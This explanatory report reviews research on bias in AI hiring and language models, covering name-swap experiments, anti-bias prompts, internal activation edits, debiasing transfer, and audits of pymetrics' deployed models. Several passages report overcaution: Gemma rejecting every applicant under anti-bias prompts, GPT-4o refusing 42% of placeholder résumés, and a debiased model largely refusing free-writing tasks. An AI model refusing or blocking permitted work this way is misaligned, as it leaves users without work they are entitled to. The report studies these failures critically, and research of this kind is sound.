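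For each set of qualifications, they compared the model's decisions under four names, one from each racial group. To calculate the bias score, they counted yes as 1 and no as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged it over all sets of qualifications, and multiplied by 100. A set scores 0 if the model gives the same answer under all four names, and 50 if it accepts two and rejects two.

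Anti-bias prompts worked badly on Gemma and LLaMA. A plain instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Four of the other five prompts reduced the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. The prompts reduced LLaMA's hiring score mostly by making it accept nearly every applicant.

Nguyen and Tan trained a search procedure on pairs of applicants to find where a model represents race. The procedure looked for a part of the activations that, when copied from one applicant to another, changed the decision in the same way as swapping their names. They then replaced each applicant's values in that part with an average across racial groups. This cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. It cut LLaMA's by 32% in admissions but did not work for hiring.

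They next applied the edit they had built for admissions to Gemma in new settings. In hiring, it cut the bias score by 63%, from 7.3 to 2.7, with little change in the overall acceptance rate. When they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but acceptance rates fell from around 40% to 5% or less for every group. This made the edited model useless for selection, although the edit would have looked successful from the bias score alone.

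By contrast, Karvonen and Marks's edit still worked after a larger change of format, from a paragraph to a full résumé. But they edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 2 to 3 billion for Nguyen and Tan. Karvonen and Marks also made a smaller change at each layer, moving activations along one direction for race and one for gender. Nguyen and Tan replaced 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations at one layer. When they removed 500 dimensions chosen at random, Gemma rejected everyone in both of the original tasks. Its collapse on bulleted lists may therefore be partly due to making a large edit to a small model.

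The measures of bias also differ. Suppose an edited model accepts ten résumés only under a white name and ten others only under a Black name. The gap in interview rates is zero, but the bias score counts all 20 inconsistent decisions. Karvonen and Marks report only the gap, so their edited models could still be giving different answers to applicants who differ only in name.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a related problem in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name barely affected the facts in a summary but affected the evaluative language, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

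The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In both, internal edits can carry over to new tasks, and the more favourable evidence comes from larger models and gentler edits. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to test both edits on the same models with the same change of format. Until then, an organisation that wants to use an internal edit should check acceptance rates as well as bias each time its prompt changes.

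### A reversal between older and newer models

Nearly all the larger models in these experiments favoured Black and female applicants, whereas experiments with human employers have usually found the opposite for race. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, examined when the direction of the bias changed. They gave fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real US job postings. The applicants in each pair were identical except for their names. Each model judged four pairs per posting on race, or 24,024 in total. The prompts did not include any instruction to avoid bias.

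The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, selected only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points from a field experiment that sent applications to 108 large US firms. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are not significant after correction for testing many models. The other four showed no clear difference.

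The thirteen models tested for gender bias showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no clear gap.

The sample of newer models is good, but the claim of a reversal depends on a single model from 2023. Other models from that year may not have favoured white men. Claude 2.0, which Tamkin and colleagues tested in 2023, already favoured women and people who were not white, although on different tasks. The small version of Gemma that Nguyen and Tan tested was released in 2024 but favoured white and Asian names. So the year of release is not enough to predict which groups a model will favour.

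### Did training overcorrect?

One popular explanation is that developers overcorrected. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which may teach it the prejudices in them. Developers then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. If that later training rewards the model for countering racism and sexism, it could make the model favor the groups the training was meant to protect.

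Tamkin and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2023. They also suggested that the people who rated the model's answers may have had different preferences from the typical US voter. Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with the explanation, partly because models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the term "over-alignment" for a similar preference that some models showed for jobs such as software engineering. None of these studies tested the explanation, because they all examined finished models.

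To establish overcorrection, researchers would first have to show that a model favoured white or male applicants before the later training and Black or female applicants afterwards. They would then have to identify the cause, for instance by training two copies of the same early model, one with the anti-bias examples and one without. If only the copy trained on those examples came to favour Black or female applicants, and more such examples strengthened the preference, overcorrection would be a convincing explanation.

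The first of these tests is possible with OLMo 3 because its developer publishes versions from several stages of training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared these versions on hiring. The earliest already favoured Black and female candidates, with estimated effects of 0.020 and 0.026 respectively. After later training, the preference for Black candidates had disappeared, while the preference for women was almost unchanged at 0.024. Overcorrection would have strengthened the preference for Black candidates rather than removed it. The gender result suggests that the preference for women came from the original documents.

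Another study of OLMo 3, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), points in the opposite direction on a different task, which tested the gender the model assumed for a person in a given occupation. By the end of training, the odds of assuming a woman were 3.14 times those for the earliest version. If the earliest version had assumed a woman half the time, the final version would do so 76% of the time. The later training clearly changed how the model associates gender with work, but that association is different from a preference for hiring women.

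The hiring comparison is more relevant to screening, so the direct evidence now leans against overcorrection, but it covers only one model. The earliest version is also hard to interpret, because models not trained to follow instructions can respond erratically to a screening request. Commercial developers could run the same comparison on their own models.

### Tests in 2026

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested an anti-bias prompt in Japanese on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike Karvonen and Marks, they also ran the models without the prompt. They converted 60 US résumés to a standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 10.

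Women scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than men with the same résumé. When the model was instructed to ignore the name and gender completely, women still scored 0.14 points higher, and the change was not statistically significant. This supports the view that such instructions do little, although the researchers tried only one wording. The bias was also small and would matter mostly for applicants close to a cut-off.

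Replacing the names with a placeholder almost eliminated the difference, but the design guaranteed this because the male and female versions of each résumé were identical without the names. The test with college affiliations shows how race can still influence a decision on a real résumé without a name. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the applications that contained it.

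Unlike some other recent tests, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste. The study varied the names on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and asked four models for judgments in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings. Newer models may have improved, or these résumés and job descriptions may not have brought out the bias. Since company details made such a difference in Karvonen and Marks's results, one good result does not show that a model is safe to use elsewhere.

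### What invented applications cannot show

Paired-application tests isolate the effect of a name, but real groups of applicants also differ in other ways. Suppose a model gives the same answer for résumés that differ only in the name, but marks people down for career breaks, which more women than men have taken. A paired test would show no gap, but the employer would still select a smaller share of women. A system with a gap close to zero in these experiments may therefore still fail the four-fifths rule.

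Most of the tests also leave out much of what a recruiter would provide. Karvonen and Marks generally gave no detailed job description, and Gao and colleagues supplied little more than the company, job title, location and date. Since adding company details changed the results so much, a full job description could change them again, in either direction. The models mostly judged one applicant at a time, whereas an employer with hundreds of applications may ask for a ranking. When Roy and colleagues asked the model to compare two résumés, the order of the résumés affected which one it chose.

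Few of these experiments can show whether the model chose good candidates. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of résumés in which one had all the relevant qualifications of the other plus some more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, but many models did worse. When the candidates were equally qualified and the model could decline to choose, it often chose one anyway. This kind of test would help check an internal edit like the one that made Gemma-3 12B recommend so many more people. However, it measures the qualifications listed on a résumé, not how well the person would do the job.

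## Experiments that carry debiasing across tasks and measures in language models

The anti-bias prompts and internal edits in the hiring experiments corrected a model for one use at a time. A developer whose model ends up in thousands of products would rather correct it once, before anyone builds on it. The way product makers adapt the model partly determines whether that early correction protects their products.

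### Correcting a model before fine-tuning

Organisations usually adapted early language models, such as BERT (released in 2018), to their own tasks by *fine-tuning* them, or training them further on examples of the task. Two teams reached different conclusions about whether a bias correction lasts through fine-tuning.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a model on one task with a bias correction built into the training, then fine-tuned it on other tasks without the correction. The tasks included detecting hate speech and predicting people's occupations. The final models were less biased than models that had started from an uncorrected version, so some of the benefit carried over.

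In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced bias in a general language model before fine-tuning it into classifiers. This had little effect on how the classifiers treated different groups, which depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the general model's bias.

Jin and colleagues corrected a model that was already performing a task, then looked for similar mistakes on related tasks. Steed and colleagues corrected the general model's associations, such as which pronoun it expects in a sentence about a nurse, then measured the errors of a finished classifier. A correction is probably more likely to survive when the later task resembles the one where developers made it. Fine-tuning can also put bias back. If the warehouse company fine-tuned a corrected model on its managers' harsh reviews of women, the model would learn the harshness again.

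### Bias before and after prompting

Most organisations now adapt a language model by prompting it, which doesn't change the model's weights. No new training data can overwrite a correction, but the model's existing biases also remain. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined how closely a model's bias before prompting matches its bias afterwards. They suspected that earlier studies had disagreed partly because those studies used one measure for the general model and another for the final task, so they designed a single measure for both.

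They used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, along the lines of "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late." To measure the model's own bias, they checked which occupation it thought more likely as a continuation of the text. To measure its bias after prompting, they asked a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations,

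bias = % of the time the model picks it when the pronoun is male − % when the pronoun is female.

If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", its bias for carpenters is +30 points. The correlation (ρ) between the 40 biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in all four models tested. On a separate set of questions about other traits, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

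A high correlation means that the same occupations are still biased in the same direction, but the bias may be smaller. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, ρ would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, a plain multiple-choice prompt reduced the average size of the bias from 22.0 points to 9.9, although ρ was 0.94. In Llama 3 8B, adding 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes cut the average bias from 27.8 points to 15.1, and ρ was still 0.91. Sivakumar and colleagues' conclusion that bias transfers through prompting therefore describes the pattern of the bias and not its size, which an employer would care about at least as much.

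They also tried several anti-bias prompts. In Llama 3 8B, instructions to avoid bias and requests to reconsider an answer left ρ at 0.96 or 0.97, and the requests to reconsider slightly increased the average bias. Two other methods had a larger effect. One asks the question with neutral placeholders before repeating it with the original words. The other puts a reversed stereotype before the question, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table shows ρ for each model.

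| Model | No anti-bias prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Neither method eliminated the link in every model. The placeholders weakened it substantially only in Llama 3 8B, where they also cut the average bias to 5.7 points. The reversed stereotype had little effect on Falcon, but in the other three models it made the correlation negative, so occupations that had leaned male tended to lean female. These models were still biased, although the average bias in Llama 3 8B fell to 18.1 points. The content of the statement mattered, because neutral sentences such as "all people are alive" changed almost nothing.

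Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts. Four models are too few to establish this. The placeholders also helped Llama 3 70B less than Llama 3 8B, even though the larger model scored much higher on the reasoning test.

They also recommend correcting bias in the general model first. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it. Their results are correlations between two measurements of the same uncorrected model. A direct test would compare corrected and uncorrected copies of a model on the same prompts across several tasks.

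### Biases that appear in one task but not another

A correction for one task helps in another only if the model shows the same bias in both. Besides hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan approvals and university admissions, looking for factors that changed a model's decisions but seldom appeared in its reasoning. They found preferences for women and for applicants from racial or ethnic minorities in all three tasks, though not in every model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in hiring, but the search found no such hidden preference in its loan or admissions decisions.

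The researchers then took three non-demographic factors from the task where they had found them and tested them in the other two:

- *Spanish.* In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 percentage points, although the job description did not mention languages. The effect was −0.5 points in loans and +4.8 in admissions, and neither was statistically significant.
- *Good English.* Three models favoured loan applications in good English by 2 to 5 points without saying so. In hiring the effect was 21.5 points, but the reasoning openly cited it in 79% of responses.
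- *Formal writing.* Both Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications by 3 to 4 points. In hiring the effect was −1.3 points and not significant.

The evidence that the preference for Spanish is specific to hiring is weak. The estimate for admissions was larger than the original effect, though less certain. According to a note beside the results, the loan test used Gemma 3 12B rather than QwQ-32B, so the model may have changed along with the task. The result for formal writing is clearer. Correcting for the effect of formal writing could help a lender that uses one of these models, but an employer might have nothing to correct.

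Arcuschin and colleagues did not test any corrections, and some of these factors may be legitimate. Good English matters for many jobs.

Bias can also depend on whether the model makes a decision or only summarises a text. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) adapted the 70 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. The models answered a yes-or-no question in one experiment and summarised the text in another. Huijzer and Chen then removed the words that revealed the person's group from each summary and asked the yes-or-no question again. The answers would have differed between groups if a model had picked out worse facts about some of them.

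When the text stated the person's group, both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans in their decisions. In the ten scenarios where the answer was not nearly certain, GPT-4o in Dutch was about 19 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when the person was African American rather than European American. The models' summaries showed almost no bias. The only significant difference was by age, in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and with so many comparisons it may be due to chance.

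An organisation that tested this kind of model only on summaries could conclude that the model needed no correction, and then get biased decisions from it. The summaries may not be entirely free of bias either, since Nghiem and colleagues found that names affected the most extreme résumé summaries.

Huijzer and Chen also tried anti-bias prompts. The best one combined rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance, and reduced the largest gap between groups by about 27% on average. Across all the prompts, the average reduction was 15% when the text stated the person's group and 9% when only a name signalled it. Recruiters usually see a name, so results from texts that state the group may be too optimistic for hiring. They report these results only for decisions, because the summaries had so little bias to reduce, so their experiment does not show whether a correction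 for decisions carries over to summaries.

### The same procedure in ten kinds of decision

An organisation can stop a model from making the decision instead of correcting the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, had a model extract facts, such as a credit score, from each case and then applied fixed rules to those facts. They tried this in ten fields, including hiring, lending and health care.

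They measured the *flip rate*, the share of decisions that change after an edit that should not matter. They edited a person's name or other demographic details, the prestige of a credential or source, or the wording of a fact, such as "5% died" instead of "95% survived". The table shows three of the fields.

| Field | What changed | Flip rate when the model decided | Flip rate with fixed rules |
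|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Credential or source | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Finance | Credential or source | 22.6% | 10.3% |
| Finance | Wording | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Education | Credential or source | Near zero | 12.2% |
| Education | Wording | Near zero | 16.3% |

The procedure eliminated flips in hiring, halved them in finance and apparently created them in education. The two columns come from different numbers of models and cases, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Basu and Chakraborty recommend fixed rules where the criteria are objective and continued monitoring where they are not. This fits the results, since a model can copy a credit score but has to judge a personal statement.

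Results also varied between models. The overall flip rate fell from 5.5% to zero for Kimi-K2.5 but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 extracted facts inconsistently. An organisation using the procedure would therefore need to retest it after switching models, even if its rules stayed the same.

This is good evidence about transfer between tasks but weak evidence about discrimination. When the models decided for themselves, changing demographic details flipped only 2.2% of decisions, while trivial changes in wording flipped about 5%. A flip rate of zero also does not show that the decisions were good, as with the prompts that made Gemma reject everyone.

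### From gender to other traits

There is more encouraging evidence that a correction for one trait can help with others. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model recognises a stereotype, explains why it is unreliable and replaces it with a fairer statement. They fine-tuned models on 500 prejudiced statements paired with corrections of this kind, along with 100 ordinary examples. They also tested a *revision* step, in which the model answers a question and then applies one of the techniques to its answer.

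To test transfer, the researchers trained language models on examples about gender alone and measured bias on other traits, such as race, age and religion. All five techniques reduced bias on these other traits. The paper gives the largest reduction as 14.8 percent in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another, which can be very different amounts.

The main result comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, but the researchers ran similar experiments on two larger models and with other starting traits. The tests measured which of two sentences a model preferred, how it answered multiple-choice questions about people, and how it interpreted pronouns, but none involved selecting applicants.

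It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from training on gender. When the training examples covered all nine traits, training alone reduced the error on one sentence-preference test by 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Revision alone reduced it by 11.8 points, and the two together reduced it by 15.0. The basic revision instruction does not mention gender, so there is no reason to expect it to work less well on religion. Some of the apparent transfer between traits may therefore come from this instruction, which the model receives each time. Revision could still be very useful to an organisation because it would not need training data for each trait, though it roughly doubles the computing time.

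However, revision does not work reliably across experiments. Raj and colleagues and Sivakumar and colleagues both tested an earlier method called self-debiasing, in which the model is asked to remove bias and answer again. Both teams used the same set of pronoun sentences and closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and measured the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that do not. Self-debiasing reduced the gap from 27.7 points to 16.9 in Raj and colleagues' test but increased it from 6.9 points to 9.4 in Sivakumar and colleagues' test. The starting gaps differ fourfold, so the way each team posed the questions and scored the answers probably mattered a great deal.

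When the model had to write freely, training plus revision made its output less harmful, but the model mostly stopped giving useful answers. Raj and colleagues had another model rate 50 sentence completions for stereotypes, demeaning language and unfair generalisations. The average harm score fell from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the score for refusing or avoiding the task rose from 0.10 to 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 2.

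### When one measure improves and another gets worse

Even two measures of the same kind can give different results for the same correction. In two tests, a model chooses between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped sentence, and an unbiased model should choose the stereotyped one half the time. Training plus revision brought Llama-3.1-8B from 65.2% to 49.1% on one test, close to the ideal 50%. On the other, it went from 58.3% to 43.9%, so a bias of about 8 points became one of about 6 points in the opposite direction.

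Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, found a clearer conflict. The study used climate-change messages that language models had written for different audiences, with 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 pairs for different age groups. Islam gave each message a score based on its words:

persuasion score = agency + certainty + 0.1 × commands.

The edits aimed to give the two messages in each pair similar scores. Simple word substitutions cut the average score gap between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309. Two language models not used in the editing then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, forcefulness and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. Both rated the messages as less alike after the edits, by 0.053 and 0.063 points. The same thing happened with the age groups, and when a language model did the rewriting.

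Part of the explanation may be that the persuasion score does not measure warmth. The original messages for women used warmer language than those for men, and edits that even out commands and expressions of certainty can leave that difference or make it more noticeable.

All the increases were statistically significant but small. The raters were also language models, and they often disagreed about individual pairs. In an exploratory check, one person's ratings correlated weakly to modestly with the models' (0.21 to 0.35). The experiment shows that improving the targeted score can worsen another measure of the same disparity, but not that readers would notice.

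Improvements carried over better to a new rater than to a new measure. In another experiment, Islam kept a rewrite only if a language model rated the two messages as more alike in the four qualities. Ratings from an independent model then confirmed an improvement in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was inconclusive. These improvements were also small, at about 0.02 on the same scale.

Islam studied persuasive messages rather than decisions about people, so the results don't show how large the conflict would be in hiring. A comparable hiring experiment could tune a correction to close the gap in interview rates and then count the applicants who would still get a different answer under another name.

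## Records from deployed hiring systems

Unlike the classifiers and language models in the experiments, the models built by the US company pymetrics were used to decide whether real people got interviews. The company's policy was to correct every model for bias before an employer used it, and it later gave outside researchers four years of its recommendations. These are the most detailed public records of how corrected hiring models treated real applicants.

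### How pymetrics corrected its models

Applicants to an employer that used pymetrics played at least twelve short online games, including one in which they popped balloons. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. The software turned each applicant's play into a few dozen numerical features, from which a model estimated how closely the applicant resembled the employer's best staff.

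Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built each model from three sets of players:

- The *in group* was typically 50 to 100 current employees who did the job well.
- The *out group* was a sample from the company's database, chosen to resemble likely applicants.
- The *bias group* was usually more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their gender and race, with equal numbers from each group that US regulators track.

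The model learned to tell the in group from the out group without any information about gender or race. To correct for bias, the software searched through combinations of game features for models that predicted well and had little bias when applied to the bias group. If men and women popped balloons differently, for example, the software could drop that feature, even if this made the model slightly less accurate.

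Most employers used cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores to sort applicants into "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". At both cut-offs, the model had to meet the four-fifths rule in the bias group for gender and for race. If no model passed, pymetrics either worked with the employer to choose a different in-group or deployed nothing. The company also said it checked its models against actual applicants every year and replaced any that failed.

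### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. The company funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results, but first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

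The auditors examined the code from seven completed projects and the full data from one, mainly to check whether the software did what the company said it did. It applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the models did not use gender or race as inputs. The auditors also tested the software with rigged data, such as an in-group with too many white men. Each time, it either found a model that passed the bias test or produced no model. A careless employee could still have deployed an unchecked model, but a second data scientist had to review each project against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

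One possible weakness was how the company handled missing data. When a player's results were incomplete, the software filled the gaps with the median for all players, and Black players tended to have more gaps. The auditors filled the gaps in the test data with more accurate methods and found that the model still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed. This is good evidence that the company ran the bias test it advertised, but it provides little evidence about real applicants, because the auditors checked the models' fairness only on the bias group. They did not audit the annual checks, and they warned that the people who apply for a particular job might differ from the bias group.

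The bias test would be misleading if, for example, Black applicants for a finance job played the games differently from Black players in the bias group. An impact ratio of 0.85 in the test could then be 0.70 in actual use.

### What happened in four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They did not know whom the employers hired, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so people without a recommendation probably had little chance of being hired.

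Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had reported similar pooled results earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

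| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

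The 82 positions make up 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants. This may be partly because a gap is easier to establish statistically in a position with many applicants.

### How pooling can hide a gap

Suppose an employer uses one vendor's models for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
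|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The two groups look perfectly equal in the pooled figures, although the warehouse model disadvantages white applicants and the finance model disadvantages Black applicants. The warehouse model's advantage for other Black applicants does not help a Black applicant whom the finance model rejects.

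Pooling positions can also hide a gap when every position disadvantages the same group. Suppose a system recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for a more selective job. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both. If 200 white applicants split evenly between the jobs, 120 are recommended, or 60%. If 180 of 200 Black applicants choose the less selective job and the rest choose the other, 108 + 6 = 114 are recommended, or 57%. The pooled ratio is 0.95. Pooling can also create a gap when both groups are recommended at the same rate within each job, if one group applies mostly for the more selective jobs.

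Something like this probably happened at pymetrics. The 11,513 recommendations missing in 82 positions equal 7.4% of the roughly 154,600 applications from Black applicants. Adding them would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the rate for white applicants. In the other positions, Black applicants must therefore have done relatively well or applied more often for jobs with high recommendation rates.

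Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for a separate test of each job, and that pooled results are at best incomplete. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote the company's own manual, which likewise instructs staff to test each combination of position and location separately. But pymetrics published pooled results, and *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes an earlier pymetrics bias test that also used data from several customers.

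Pooling data is sometimes reasonable. The federal guidelines reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar use elsewhere, when the numbers for one procedure are too small to be reliable. That could justify combining data from two small warehouses that use the same model, but not from warehouse and finance jobs. New York City's audit rules, however, let vendors pool data from several employers.

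### How reliable the per-position results are

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore underestimated total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected, since they could not count anyone who did not report a race, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported one. But the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low for the positions they could not test, which were more than half of the 1,746.

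Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model really recommended both groups at the same rate. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but with 772 tests, chance alone could push many below that level. Bommasani and colleagues used the *Benjamini-Hochberg correction*, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

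p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests.

That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and about 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest. On average, no more than about 5% of the significant results should be false alarms, or around 4 of the 82 positions.

Before this correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Some of the 54 that dropped out probably had real gaps. Suppose a model recommends 12 of 30 Black applicants and 180 of 300 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67 and the p-value is about 0.03, so the result would be statistically significant if that position were tested alone, but probably not if it were one of 772. On the other hand, the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position. Some group will do best by chance even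 if a model treats all groups alike, which makes the p-values somewhat too small. Neither problem is large enough to eliminate the main result.

The legal meaning of the result is less certain. Only about a third of the applicants with a recorded country were in the United States, and the most common city was London, so US employment law would not have covered some of these positions. Even where it did apply, employers could have defended the tests as job-related, and the researchers had no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs.

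### How much the correction achieved

These results show that adverse impact remained in some positions despite the company's correction, but not how much the correction reduced it, because the researchers had no uncorrected models to compare. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants might have been 40%, or 11%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, goes too far in saying that the tools "increase racial bias". Bana, one of those authors, says in an interview with Smith (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence.

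There was no comparison with human recruiters either. Bommasani and colleagues mention a field experiment that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, but that figure measures only the effect of a name, so it is not comparable with 10.6%.

The missing comparison with uncorrected models would have been fairly easy to make. The company stored each applicant's game results and could run any surviving model on them again. For another part of the study, it ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants. It could have trained uncorrected versions of some models, run them on the same applicants, and compared the recommendations.

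Bana suggests two reasons for the gaps: behaviour in the games may act as a proxy for race, and the employees whom the models learned from may not have been diverse. Both are plausible reasons for a model to be biased before correction. They do not explain why a biased model would pass a test on the bias group and then fail with real applicants. Several other explanations could:

- *Different applicants.* A cut-off at the 50th percentile recommends half of the people used to set it. The average position recommended 58% of its applicants. If the 0.5 cut-off in the records corresponds to that percentile, which the paper does not make entirely clear, real applicants scored higher than the people on whom pymetrics set the cut-off. The difference might not have been the same for every racial group.
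- *Luck in the test.* A bias group of 10,000 has about 2,000 people from each of five racial groups. With half of them recommended, chance alone would typically move an impact ratio by about 0.03. The software also searched many models for one that passed, which favours models that were lucky in that particular sample. This could explain a ratio of 0.77 in use but not one of 0.60.
- *Changes for particular employers.* Employers could ask for a different bias test. One of the seven projects in the audit had heavily modified code, and the auditors said their conclusions did not cover customised models.
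- *Gaps in later checks.* The company's manual told staff to leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a position. In a position with 5,000 applicants, that could mean ignoring 99 Black applicants.

Neither team examined whether the annual checks had found any of these gaps or led pymetrics to replace a model. The company used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, including 42 models that served more than one employer. Comparing the same model's impact ratios at different employers would help test transfer more directly, by showing how much its fairness depended on who applied. Bommasani and colleagues do not report this comparison, and their access to the data ended in December 2025.

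Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The data agreement entitled pymetrics to start fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe its efforts, but the published paper describes none.

### Rejection by many employers that use one vendor

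A flaw that survives correction can affect the same person repeatedly if many employers use the same vendor. The pymetrics system kept applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. Employers with different models would therefore judge an applicant on largely the same evidence, and employers that shared a model would get exactly the same score for that applicant.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. As a rough comparison, if rejections were independent and every application faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers' baseline used the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to, and the observed figure was still significantly higher. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected by all of them. This often-quoted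 figure is much less precise because it represents only about 21 people.

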